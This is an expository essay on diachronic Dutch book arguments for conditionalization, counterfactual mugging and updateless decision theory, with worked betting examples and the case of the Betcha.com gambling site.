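# Diachronic Dutch book arguments and updateless decision theory

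## Bets, credences and policies

A diachronic Dutch book is a series of bets that a bookmaker offers an agent at different times. Each bet is acceptable to her when it is offered, but together they lose her money however things turn out. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used Dutch books of this kind to argue about how a rational person should change her beliefs when she learns something. They also bear on the question in decision theory of whether an agent should decide afresh each time information arrives or do what the best plan made in advance would have prescribed. Theories that favour the plan are called updateless decision theories.

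A small case shows what is in dispute. You and a stranger bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads she pays you $120, and if it lands tails you pay her $100. It has landed tails, so you owe $100. Paying will gain you nothing now: no court enforces the debt, nobody else will hear of it, and you will never meet her again. But the stranger is a good judge of people, and she would not have made the bet had she expected you to keep your money. Only someone who pays could have had the chance at the $120. Does rationality tell you to pay? (Honesty very likely does. Suppose, though, that money is all you care about.)

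The stranger is a predictor, someone whose earlier conduct depended on a reliable forecast of what you would do. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post that gave a much-discussed thought experiment its name, the predictor is Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and never forecasts wrongly. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. You hear of the arrangement only after the toss, so you could not have promised to pay or bound yourself to do so beforehand.

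### Credence as a betting price

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent's credence in a claim is usually measured by the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet with stake S costs qS, where q is the credence. The buyer gains S − qS if the claim is true and loses qS if it is false.

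Real people do not always bet this way. The same entry describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 gambles but sensibly refuse to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions a person who turns down a cheap bet on something she firmly believes because she so dislikes the anxiety of gambling. Betting arguments usually avoid these complications by assuming an agent who cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

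Such an agent can still get into trouble if her credences fit together badly. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes a man called Alan whose credence that all whales are mammals is 0.6 and whose credence that not all whales are mammals is 0.5. With dollars in place of her pounds, a bookmaker sells him a $1 bet on each claim at his own prices:

| | All whales are mammals | Not all whales are mammals |
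|---|---|---|
| Bet on the claim, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Bet on its negation, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Alan pays $1.10 and gets back $1, whatever the truth about whales, even though he thought each price was fair. The pair of bets is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money in every possible outcome.

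He is sure to lose because his two credences add up to 1.1. Had they been 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from him for 90 cents and collected $1. By the Dutch book theorem, some set of bets guarantees a loss whenever an agent's prices break the axioms of probability. These axioms require that no credence is negative, that a logically certain claim has credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B when the two cannot both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

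For a Dutch book to guarantee a profit, the bookmaker must be able to foresee that profit from the agent's credences, without inside knowledge of how the bets will come out. In Mahtani's example, Betty knows that someone has just tossed a fair coin but cannot see it. She pays 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads, and loses because the coin landed tails. This is not a Dutch book, because the coin might have landed heads. The same restriction applies when the bets come at different times. A bookmaker who could arrange to offer Betty her bet only when the coin had landed tails would win every time, but Mahtani disallows such schemes because there is nothing wrong with Betty's credences. A proper diachronic Dutch book requires a plan, fixed at the start, that specifies which bet to offer in which circumstances and yields the bookmaker a profit in all of them.

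### Learning by conditionalization

Credences change as evidence comes in, and the standard rule for changing them is conditionalization: on learning E and nothing more, make the new credence in A equal to the old credence in A given E. In symbols, the new credence is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

where P stands for the old credences and P(E) must be above zero. The credences an agent has before the observations in question are her prior.

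A traveller wonders whether her train will be late and whether it will snow overnight. Her prior is 0.3 for snow and a late train, 0.1 for snow and a punctual one, 0.2 for a dry night and a late train, and 0.4 for a dry night and a punctual one. Her credence in a late train is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In the morning she sees snow. Following the steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets the two dry possibilities to zero, then scales up the other two so that they sum to 1. Dividing 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Her credence in a late train is now 0.75, and she values a $1 bet on it at 75 cents instead of 50. She still thinks a late train in snow is three times as likely as a punctual one in snow, as she did before the snow fell. This calculation assumes that she learns only that it snowed. If she had also learned that ploughs had been out since midnight, 0.75 might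 no longer be the right figure.

*Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates the rule with the thought that what we learn should reflect what we earlier supposed. On the evening before, the traveller's fair price is 75 cents for a bet that is refunded if it does not snow and otherwise pays $1 if the train is late. To conditionalize is to keep that price once it has snowed. If an agent plans to change the price, a bookmaker can use the classic diachronic Dutch book against her.

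### Policies before and after the evidence

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Suppose someone will offer the traveller, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the train is late, and she can look out of the window before answering. She will see either snow or no snow, and she can buy or decline in each case, so she has four policies. Judging a policy ex ante means evaluating it by the prior, before the observation. Buying only if it has snowed has an expected gain of 6 cents, because she buys with probability 0.4 and the bet is then worth 15 cents more than its price. Never buying gains nothing, always buying loses 10 cents on average, and buying only if it has not snowed loses 16 cents on average.

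She can also judge the bet ex post, using her updated credences after she sees whether there is snow. If there is snow, the bet is worth 75 cents to her and she buys it. If the ground is dry, it is worth about 33 cents and she declines. She would make the same choices under the best policy. The two ways of judging agree because what she would have done on a dry morning doesn't affect what she receives on a snowy one.

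In the bet with the stranger it does make a difference, because your policy for tails determines whether you can win anything on heads. Judged ex ante, paying on tails is worth $10 (half of $120 minus half of $100), while keeping the money is worth nothing, because the stranger would foresee it and there would be no bet. Judged ex post, after tails, paying costs you $100 and keeping the money costs nothing. The ranking reverses, although you did nothing wrong in taking account of how the coin fell. The gap is wider in Nesov's case, where the policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) and minus $100 after tails. According to the entry on counterfactual mugging at LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion has taken place, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance should do so, but disagree about someone who had no such chance.

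Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. CDT judges an act by what it would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the agent cannot now change the forecast, and that taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off whatever the forecast was, so CDT recommends taking both. EDT judges an act by the expected outcome given that one performs it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000 and an agent who takes both can expect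 $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one.

How an agent treats her evidence is separate from how she weighs causes. An updateful agent updates on her observations and then picks the act with the highest expected value by her new credences. An updateless agent uses her prior to find the best policy, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation she has made. CDT and EDT in their usual form are both updateful, as LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory points out, because both evaluate acts by the agent's current beliefs.

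### Avoiding losses, keeping to plans and trusting the prior

Three claims about how an agent should behave over time are easy to confuse. The first is that she should avoid sure losses, meaning that no bookmaker following a fixed plan should be able to take her money whatever happens. The second is that her later choices should agree with her earlier plan, which is roughly what decision theorists mean by dynamic consistency. The third is that she should do what looked best according to her prior, even after learning how the coin landed.

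An agent can depart from the best plan without suffering a sure loss. Someone who turns Omega down acts against the policy that looked best before the toss, but she ends up with exactly what she started with whichever way the coin lands. Someone who would pay loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. Refusing therefore leaves the agent worse off than paying if the coin lands heads, but better off if it lands tails, so it is not a sure loss even compared with paying.

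You can also keep to a plan without choosing by your prior. Nesov imagines that you knew of Omega's offer in advance and signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse to pay Omega $100. After the coin lands tails, you would pay on the basis of your current credences, because refusing would lose you $1,000 instead of $100. You would follow the plan even though you had updated on everything you saw.

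People can also depart from their plans without having learned anything. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount rewards steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Such a person may value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two, but if both dates are a year further off, she may much prefer to wait the extra week for the $200. As the year passes, her preference for waiting fades, even if her credences stay the same. Choosing by her prior credences would not by itself help her, because the change is in how she values the money.

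Choosing by the prior is distinctive in who benefits. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the gain in expected value goes to what *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls "other possible selves", in whom the agent no longer believes after seeing tails. The post adds that the claim of a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. If the prior for heads is one half, paying Omega has a much higher expected value than refusing, but if it is below about 1 percent, under the same rule the agent should keep the $100, even though the agent has seen the coin land tails in both cases.

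## How a bookmaker profits from an agent who does not conditionalize

The best-known diachronic Dutch book began as a course handout. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (1999) recalls that he wrote it in 1972 believing the argument was already well known, but then could not find it in print. He showed it to Paul Teller, who published it in 1973 with full acknowledgement, and Teller's article became the standard source. Lewis's own text appeared only in 1999. He argues that any agent who plans to respond to evidence other than by conditionalizing has exposed herself to a sure loss, and he describes the bets that would produce it.

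### The four bets

An art dealer owns a painting that may not be genuine. Tomorrow a laboratory will report whether its pigments are the right age. Let A be the claim that the painting is genuine and E the claim that the pigments are the right age. The dealer's credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in A given E is 0.8, so her credence that both are true is 0.4. If the laboratory reports E, conditionalization would set her credence in A to 0.8, but she plans to set it to only 0.6. The bookmaker knows her credences and her plan, but he knows no more about the painting than she does.

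Today he sells her three bets, each at her own fair price:

- $1 if E and A are both true, for $0.40;
- $0.80 if E is false, for $0.40;
- $0.20 if E is true, for $0.10.

If the laboratory reports E, the bookmaker buys a $1 bet on A from the agent for $0.60, which is her fair price by then. If it reports that E is false, he makes no further trades.

| | E true, A true | E true, A false | E false |
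|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $1 on E and A, for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| Buys $0.80 on not-E, for $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Buys $0.20 on E, for $0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sells $1 on A, for $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The two 40-cent bets together cost the dealer 80 cents. If E is false she gets her 80 cents back, and if E is true she holds a $1 bet on A, so the pair amounts to a refundable bet on A, like the traveller's bet on the late train. When the report is E, the bookmaker buys that bet back for 60 cents. On these transactions alone, she would lose 20 cents if E is true and break even otherwise. The small bet on E spreads that loss across both cases. She pays 10 cents for it and gets 20 back if E is true, so she ends up 10 cents down either way.

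These are the bets in Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, with numbers put in. In general the agent loses

[P(A | E) − planned credence in A] × P(E),

which for the dealer is (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.10. A narrow gap or an unlikely E makes the loss small, but the bookmaker can always raise the stakes.

Suppose she had planned to give A too high a probability, 0.9, if the report is E. The bookmaker then reverses the trades on A. Today he buys the refundable bet from her for 80 cents, and if the report is E, she buys a $1 bet on A back from him for 90 cents. These trades lose her 10 cents if E is true and nothing if it is false. He still sells her a bet on E, which now costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if E is true, so she loses 5 cents overall whatever happens.

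Skyrms has the bookmaker add a small premium to each transaction, to answer the worry that the dealer could just as well decline a fair bet. With an extra cent each time, she prefers taking each of the four bets to declining it, but she still loses 6 cents if E is true and 7 if it is false.

### Why conditionalizers are safe

Skyrms proved in 1987 that conditionalizers cannot lose money in the same way. If they could, these losses would give little reason to conditionalize. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* gives the exact setting for both results. The agent is about to learn exactly one proposition from a finite list. The propositions are mutually exclusive, one of them must be true, and she gives each a credence above zero. In that setting, a bookmaker can rig a diachronic Dutch book against anyone who departs from conditionalization,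 but not against an agent who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the probability axioms.

The proof shows that the bookmaker can replace any bet he would make tomorrow with bets made today. Suppose the dealer does plan to move to 0.8 after a report of E. Then any bet on A that the bookmaker could make with her at 80 cents after that report, he could make now by trading the two 40-cent bets. The same holds for every other report and every other claim, so his whole plan is equivalent to a set of bets made today. The dealer's prices today satisfy the axioms, so no such set guarantees her a loss.

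Together the two theorems show that conditionalization is the only update rule that protects an agent from a sure loss. Rescorla warns against confusing these mathematical results with the philosophical argument based on them, which also assumes that a rational agent would not be open to such a loss.

### Two prices for one transaction

Lewis thought the agent's fault was having "contradictory opinions" about the value of a single transaction. The bets merely reveal this fault, so his criticism does not depend on the danger of meeting such a bookmaker. Few art dealers ever meet one, and those who did could decline to trade.

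He argues that the refundable bet on A has the same outcome as the pair of bets that the dealer buys today, which fixes its price at 80 cents. It also has the same outcome as waiting for the laboratory's report and trading a $1 bet on A only if the report is E. By her own updating rule, the price in that trade will be 60 cents. She therefore has two prices for the same thing, depending on whether someone describes it to her as a bet with a refund or as a bet made later. Frank Ramsey made a similar complaint in 1926 about people whose credences break the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered", which he thought absurd.

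This reading depends on counting the agent's plan for tomorrow as part of what she thinks today. It doesn't matter how rare bookmakers are or whether she likes gambling. If you asked the dealer this morning about selling a bet on A for 60 cents after a report of E, she would call it a bad deal, because she now thinks the bet would be worth 80 cents after that report. She has not yet adopted the 60-cent price. Some philosophers, including David Christensen, deny that a mismatch between a person's views at two times is a fault in the way a mismatch at one time is. The technical premises can be examined without settling that dispute.

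### An agent with no announced rule

The bookmaker chose his opening bets because he knew that the dealer would move to 0.6. If she had been going to move to 0.9, he would have needed the opposite bets. One objection, therefore, is that the argument applies only to someone who has settled on a rule that the bookmaker can learn in advance. According to *Dutch book arguments and consistency*, an agent who just chooses new credences after the news arrives, by whatever method, is not open to a Dutch book on that account.

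If the dealer has no plan, the bookmaker could lose money whether he buys or sells the refundable bet. Suppose that on hearing E she might settle on 0.6 or on 0.9. If he sells her the bet for 80 cents and she settles on 0.9, he has to pay 90 cents to buy it back, and loses 10 cents. If he buys it from her for 80 cents and she settles on 0.6, he can sell it back for only 60 cents, and loses 20 cents.

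Keeping a rule secret is another matter, and here Lewis's reading supplies an answer. A dealer who has a plan and tells nobody still has two prices for one transaction. The bookmaker may not know which bets to offer her, but the bets exist, and anyone who could see her plan could write them down. Nor does he need a perfect view into her mind. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) shows that an agent who follows some rule other than conditionalization remains open to a sure loss even if the bookmaker has no infallible access to her credences. (The same paper finds that a neighbouring argument, for the principle that one's present credences should defer to one's expected future ones, does need that assumption, and rejects the argument for this reason.)

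Skyrms concedes that Lewis's proof shows which updating rule is safe but does not show that an agent must have one. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, therefore lists as a separate premise that ideally rational agents follow some rule, and notes that an agent who picks her new credences at random escapes the argument.

The bookmaker can still exploit her in some cases, however. *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew 2020) proves a more general theorem about all the credences an agent might come to have, whether or not a rule produces them. She is safe from a sure loss only if her present credences are a weighted average of those possible later ones. Suppose that after learning E, the dealer without a rule might settle on a credence of 0.6 or 0.7, but never on anything higher. The bookmaker can sell her the refundable bet for 80 cents, knowing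 that he can buy it back for 70 at most. Having no rule protects her only if her later credence might be either above or below 0.8. If it might be 0.6 or 0.9, she is safe, because 0.8 is one third of 0.6 plus two thirds of 0.9.

So the objection about rules succeeds, but it establishes less than it seems to. The argument gives no grounds for criticizing a person for the credence she actually arrives at on a particular morning. Pettigrew makes a similar point about conditionalization, which he says governs how you should plan or be disposed to update, and only indirectly what you then do. But an agent who can foresee that the news will leave her below 0.8, however erratically she gets there, is already open to a Dutch book.

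### An agent who sees the book coming

The dealer knows her own plan as well as the bookmaker does. If she can also work out what he will do tomorrow, why would she buy the three bets he is offering?

Isaac Levi raised this objection in 1987, and Maher (1992) developed it in *Diachronic Rationality*. Maher treats the bets as a sequence of decisions, to be judged by looking ahead. The dealer can see at the first step that if she buys today and the report is E, she will sell for 60 cents tomorrow. She declines because buying would lead to a certain loss of 10 cents, which she can avoid by not betting. The prices can still be her fair prices even though she declines, as Maher shows with an analogy about tax. You think that rain tomorrow is as likely as not, and someone offers you an even bet on it, but you know you will owe tax on any winnings and cannot deduct any losses. You would turn the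 bet down, and your credence in rain would still be one half. The bookmaker's later offer, like the tax, gives the dealer a reason to refuse a bet at a price she considers fair.

Maher thinks the bookmaker cannot show that she is irrational by leaving her unsure whether he will return. If she considers the second offer unlikely enough, she will buy today and may then lose, but she will have taken a risk in the hope of a gain, which people often do sensibly. The bookmaker could make her lose whenever he liked, but Maher observes that your neighbour could also shoot you as you walk past his house, and it isn't irrational to go for a walk.

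Skyrms answered the following year. He first pointed out that there is no mistake in the original theorem, where the agent posts her prices and must honour them even if she distrusts a customer. He then granted that the bookmaker discloses his whole plan beforehand and that the agent can use it in deciding whether to trade. The Dutch book still works, because the bookmaker planned to make an offer tomorrow if the report is E, and he can make it whether or not she buys anything today. Maher had assumed that if she turned the bookmaker away today, he would not return.

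On that assumption, if she declines today and the report is E, the dealer will offer her 60 cents for a $1 bet on A, and she will accept because she will then think the price fair. By her present credences, she would be selling a bet worth 80 cents for 60. The chance of this is one half, so declining has an expected cost of 10 cents. Buying today has a certain cost of 10 cents, so she is indifferent. If the dealer pays her a premium of one cent per transaction, buying today costs her only 6 or 7 cents, while declining has an expected cost of 9.5 cents because she collects at most one premium. She therefore buys today, even though she foresees the Dutch book.

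Levi also worried that the bookmaker's threat to come back might be a bluff. The threat is credible if the bookmaker starts with the same credences as the dealer and conditionalizes. After a report of E, the bet on A is worth 80 cents to him and he is offering 60, so he expects to gain by coming back. Skyrms also lets the agent choose her updating rule at the outset, knowing that she faces such an opponent. If she chooses conditionalization, they agree on every price and neither expects to gain from a trade, whereas with any other rule she expects to lose.

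So foresight alone does not protect her. She could avoid the loss if she could hold herself tomorrow to today's price and refuse to sell for less than 80 cents after a report of E, but then she would be betting exactly as a conditionalizer does. (Whether she might take the first three bets and then back out of the fourth is a separate question, which depends on who would deal with her afterwards.) The strengthened argument does have a limitation, because her loss becomes certain only through her own preference for making it certain. If she declines, she has an expected loss, but she comes out 60 cents ahead if the report is E and the painting is a fake.

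### Evidence that overlaps

The possible reports on Lewis's list are mutually exclusive. Gallow shows that without this condition, the argument fails and instead counts against conditionalization.

In his example, a psychologist has put an object in a room. It is either a sphere or a cube, and either green or blue, but it is not a blue cube. You will go in and learn one thing about it. A truthful friend who has already been inside tells you that you will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical. You give a credence of one third to each of the three remaining possibilities: a green cube, a green sphere and a blue sphere.

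If you learn that the object is green, you rule out the blue sphere, and conditionalizing raises your credence in a green sphere to one half. If you learn that it is spherical, you rule out the green cube, and your credence again rises to one half. Since it rises either way, a bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on a green sphere from you now for 33 cents and sell it back to you afterwards for 50 cents. Conditionalizing therefore guarantees that you lose 17 cents.

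Moving your credence to one half straight away, because you are bound to end up there, does not help. Either piece of news would then take you from one half to two thirds, and if you moved to two thirds, either would take you to four fifths. Gallow finds that infinitely many updating strategies are safe here, but conditionalization is not among them. One safe strategy is to keep your credence in a green sphere at one third whatever you learn.

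An obvious reply is that nobody would be in this position. If you feel the object in the dark, you learn both that it is spherical and that you found this out by touch. Your full evidence then excludes the evidence you would have had in a lit room, so the two no longer overlap. Lewis seems to have thought that this is always so for an ideal agent. Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield make the related proposal that you should conditionalize on the fact that E is what you learned instead of on E itself. If you were as likely to learn a green sphere's colour as its shape, conditionalizing on the fact that you learned "green" leaves your credence in a green sphere at one third, and the bookmaker gets nothing.

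The reply works for the psychologist's room, but it assumes that an agent can always tell exactly what her evidence is. Timothy Williamson has argued that she cannot when her perception is inexact. Gallow adds cases where what she learns depends on a theory she is unsure of, and cases where someone else ran the experiment and she might easily have heard nothing. Gallow also answers the charge that the bookmaker must be cheating because he has to know which evidence came in. The bookmaker only needs to be disposed to offer the second bet when the evidence arrives, just as the agent is disposed to change her credence then, and neither has to know more than the other.

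Gallow concludes that defenders of conditionalization cannot appeal to Dutch books even where the evidence does not overlap. Imagine two other people in the queue with the same credences as you. The friend tells one of them that she will learn the colour, green or blue, and tells the other that she will learn the shape, cube or sphere. Each faces possibilities that exclude one another, so each must conditionalize to avoid a sure loss. Now suppose that the right response to evidence depends only on your prior and on the evidence. Then you must respond to "green" as the first of them would and to "spherical" as the second would. That means conditionalizing on both, which, as we have just seen, costs you 17 cents. Someone who accepts such cases has to give up either the ban on sure losses or the idea that what you might have learned instead is irrelevant. Conditionalization, as people ordinarily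 understand it, includes the second idea, so its defenders would have to give up the ban, which Dutch book arguments rely on.

The argument depends on whether the cases are possible, and it is weaker the more an agent knows about her own evidence. The classic result holds for the dealer, who will receive a report with one of two answers.

### Evidence that is false, inexact or unforeseen

The laboratory could still make a mistake, leaving the dealer certain that the pigments are the right age when they aren't. The four bets then fail to guarantee a loss. Suppose she becomes certain of E, but E is false and the painting is a fake. She has paid 90 cents for the first three bets and collects 80 cents on the one against E. She also sells the bet on A for 60 cents and never has to pay out, so she makes a profit of 50 cents.

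Lewis knew that he had excluded this. Gallow quotes his description of a "severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence". *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022), also by Rescorla, removes the restriction. In Pettigrew's account, the bookmaker makes the same offer on the second day whatever the agent then believes, and chooses one that she will find acceptable in every case.

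In the dealer's case, the bookmaker can do this by buying back the refundable bet with the refund still attached. Today he sells her the same three bets as before. Tomorrow, whatever the laboratory reports, he pays her 60 cents for her promise to pay him $1 if E and A are both true and 60 cents if E is false. She accepts because she values the promise at 60 cents either way. If she has become certain of E, this is because her credence in A is 0.6, and if she has become certain that E is false, it is because she expects to pay exactly 60 cents. When the truth about the pigments comes out, she has lost 10 cents whether or not E was true, regardless of what she believed in between.

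Pettigrew's condition on averages gives the same result without any bets. The dealer's credence in E today is 0.5. Only the outcome in which she becomes certain of E gives E any credence, so that outcome must have a weight of 0.5 in the average. Her credence today in E and A together is 0.4, and this must equal 0.5 times the credence in A she plans to have after learning E. That planned credence must therefore be 0.8.

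Another of Rescorla's extensions covers evidence that had a credence of zero. An exact reading of any continuous quantity, such as the mass of a star, normally has probability zero beforehand. The formula for conditionalization then divides by zero, and the expression for the dealer's loss equals zero. Rescorla replaces the formula with Andrey Kolmogorov's more general account of conditional probability and proves both the theorem and its converse for it. In this setting too, Rescorla's *Non-factive Kolmogorov conditionalization* drops the assumption that the evidence is true.

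All of these theorems assume that someone can list beforehand everything the agent might learn. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, doubts that this is ever possible in serious forecasting. A weather forecaster announces probabilities for the coming days, and the next morning he knows whether it rained. He also has overnight data from weather stations around the globe, and nobody listed in advance every form those data might take.

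Vovk proves that once outside information can arrive, avoiding Dutch books places no restriction on how forecasts made at different times relate to one another. For any sequence of outcomes and any sequence of forecasts that never gives a possible outcome zero probability, there is a larger probability model in which extra information arrives along the way. In this model, each forecast results from conditionalizing on everything learned so far, and those forecasts and outcomes had a positive probability of occurring together. A bettor whose bets must be fair under every such model can never win without having risked a loss.

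This doesn't contradict Lewis, who fixed the possible reports and the agent's response to each before any betting began. But an onlooker who sees the dealer move to 0.6 after a report of E can't tell, without knowing her plan, whether she has broken the rule or noticed something odd about the signature.

Vovk replaces the sure loss with a weaker test. A sceptic starts with a small sum, buys tickets on future events at the forecaster's prices, and sells them when the prices change, never staking more than he has. Suppose the price of a $1 ticket on rain next Sunday is 20 cents on Monday, 80 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday and 80 on Thursday. A sceptic who buys with all his money at 20 and sells at 80 each time turns $1 into $16. This is not a Dutch book, because he could have lost his dollar. Still, Vovk counts such a large gain from so small a risk as evidence that the forecasts do not agree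 with reality.

### Wrong models and approximate updating

An agent can also conditionalize by Bayes' rule but be wrong about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Catonini and Lanzani study such agents in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*. A bookmaker cannot guarantee that such an agent loses on every occasion, but can guarantee that she loses on average.

Their example is a man called Larry, who wants to see the New Year's fireworks. The fireworks are at the square, the marina or the park, and he takes the first bus that comes, which is equally likely to go to any of the three. When he arrives at the wrong place, he becomes convinced that the fireworks are at a particular one of the other two: the square if he is at the marina, the marina if he is at the park, and the park if he is at the square. He may wrongly believe that where the bus goes is related to where the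 fireworks are. He will then take a bet that wins 9 units if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up in either of the two wrong places, and he guesses right from one and wrong from the other, so he loses half a unit per bet on average. He may win on any particular night, but a whole city of Larrys would lose money every year, wherever the fireworks were.

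To be safe from this second kind of book, an agent needs correct probabilities for the evidence and a coherent way of using them. Lewis's bets test only whether she conditionalizes on her own prior, so she can pass even if that prior is thoroughly mistaken.

Many statistical and machine-learning models fail even that test, because they update by some approximation to conditionalization. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much such a failure could cost. They define D as the largest difference, for any event, between the probability a model currently assigns and its current expectation of the probability it will assign after updating. If the model's liability is limited to its wealth, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at most D/(1 + D) of that wealth. For the dealer, D is 0.1, the difference between her credence of 0.4 in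 "E and A" and the 0.3 that her plan implies, so the limit is about 9 percent. Reason and colleagues stress that a large D does not mean that either prediction is inaccurate. The dealer would lose 10 cents even if her 0.6 were closer to the truth about the painting than 0.8.

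## Why an agent should pay after losing a bet

The art dealer's sure loss depends on her paying what she owes. In the fourth bet she takes 60 cents from the bookmaker and promises him $1 if the painting is genuine. If the laboratory reports E, the painting is genuine, and she doesn't pay the $1, she ends up 90 cents ahead instead of 10 cents down. In the other two cases she owes nothing on that bet, so she still loses 10 cents.

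| | E true, A true | E true, A false | E false |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays her debts | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| She defaults on the fourth bet | +$0.90 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| She defaults and he withholds what he owes her | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Planning to default is worth 30 cents to her by the credences she has before the report, and Lewis's bets are no longer a Dutch book.

As the last row of the table shows, the bookmaker owes her $1 on the first bet in exactly the case where she owes him $1 on the fourth, so he can protect himself by cancelling one debt against the other. If she had sold the fourth bet to somebody else, that buyer would need a deposit from her instead.

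An agent can default only on a bet she sells. Alan bought his two bets about whales and paid in full before anyone checked the facts, so he couldn't default. If his credences had been too low, he would have sold the bets instead, and he could have kept the bookmaker's money and refused to pay when he lost. Dutch book arguments therefore rely on the assumption that the agent pays. An agent who doesn't pay can escape many Dutch books without conditionalizing, but she may find that nobody will bet with her.

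### The refused-bets argument

The case for paying can be put in five steps:

1. Two people agree on a bet before either knows how it will come out, and at that point the agent wants the bet.
2. Once she has lost, paying only costs her money.
3. Other people can tell whether she pays when she loses, either from her record or by forecasting what she will do.
4. They don't bet with people who don't pay.
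5. An agent who won't pay after a loss therefore misses bets that she would have wanted.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its parts appear in the debates on counterfactual mugging, but nobody there seems to have set it out in full.

One comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* compares Omega's request with a lost bet and asks why anyone pays in the ordinary case. The commenter thinks people pay either because others would punish them for defaulting or because they care about keeping their word. Nobody will punish an agent for refusing Omega, so whether she pays depends on whether she feels bound by a promise she never made. The commenter regards that as a moral question with no objective answer.

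Another commenter imagines that you made a drunken bet in a pub, $100 against $200 on a coin flip, and lost. The next morning the other man is on the phone, and you could get away with not paying. The commenter thinks most people would pay because of their conscience. Someone replies that the story omits the most important condition in Nesov's case, which is that you could have won only if you were someone who would have paid. The man in the pub was too drunk to judge whether you would pay. The refused-bets argument needs that condition because it relies on the agent's interest in money, not her conscience.

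Even if all five steps are right, they show only that it is profitable to be a person who pays. They don't settle whether it is rational to pay once you have lost, which depends a good deal on how other people find out whether you are such a person.

### Paying to keep a good record

Suppose other people go by your record. Every week you can bet on a fair coin, winning $120 on heads and losing $100 on tails, until you default. After that nobody bets with you again. Each bet is worth $10 to you on average. Let the discount factor d be the chance that there will be another week's betting after this one (or, if you are impatient, the value today of a dollar next week). The bets still to come are worth

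10d + 10d² + 10d³ + … = 10d / (1 − d).

After a loss, paying is worthwhile if the expected value of future bets is at least $100, which means that d must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. At exactly 10/11, you can expect ten more bets, whose combined value equals the debt.

You could instead plan to bet until your first loss and then disappear. Before the first bet, that plan is worth 60/(1 − d/2), while always paying is worth 10/(1 − d). Both are worth $110 when d is 10/11. At 0.95, always paying is worth $200 and disappearing about $114, but at 0.9 disappearing is slightly better, at $109 against $100. The threshold also rises if some defaults stay hidden. If only half become known, you need to expect twenty more bets before paying is worth it.

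An updateful agent who has just seen tails can pay for the sake of next week's bet, without looking back at what seemed best before the toss.

Betcha.com, a website that opened in Washington State in June 2007, ran on the same principle. It charged people a fee to arrange bets with one another. According to Courthouse News, the site held the money in escrow, and the loser had 72 hours to decline to pay by clicking a button. Otherwise, the winner got the money. If a loser declined, her honour rating fell and other users could leave negative feedback. Rose (2010), in *Betcha.com Wins Big, for the Moment*, quotes the site's warning that people who didn't pay "may find it tough to get action in the future".

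Nick Jenkins, the founder of Betcha.com, had a legal reason for letting losers refuse to pay. State law defined gambling partly by an understanding that the winner would receive something of value, and on Betcha.com the winner might not. The Spokesman-Review's *Gambling website violates state law, court rules* reported the company's claim that losers could refuse to pay without fear of violence. The state's gambling commission raided the office a month after the site opened. The Court of Appeals sided with Jenkins in 2009 because customers had agreed in advance that nobody was obliged to pay, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 in September 2010. *P2P Gambling Site is Illegal Bookmaker* (Goldman, 2010) explains that the court held that charging people for the opportunity to bet was bookmaking, even if losers could refuse to pay.

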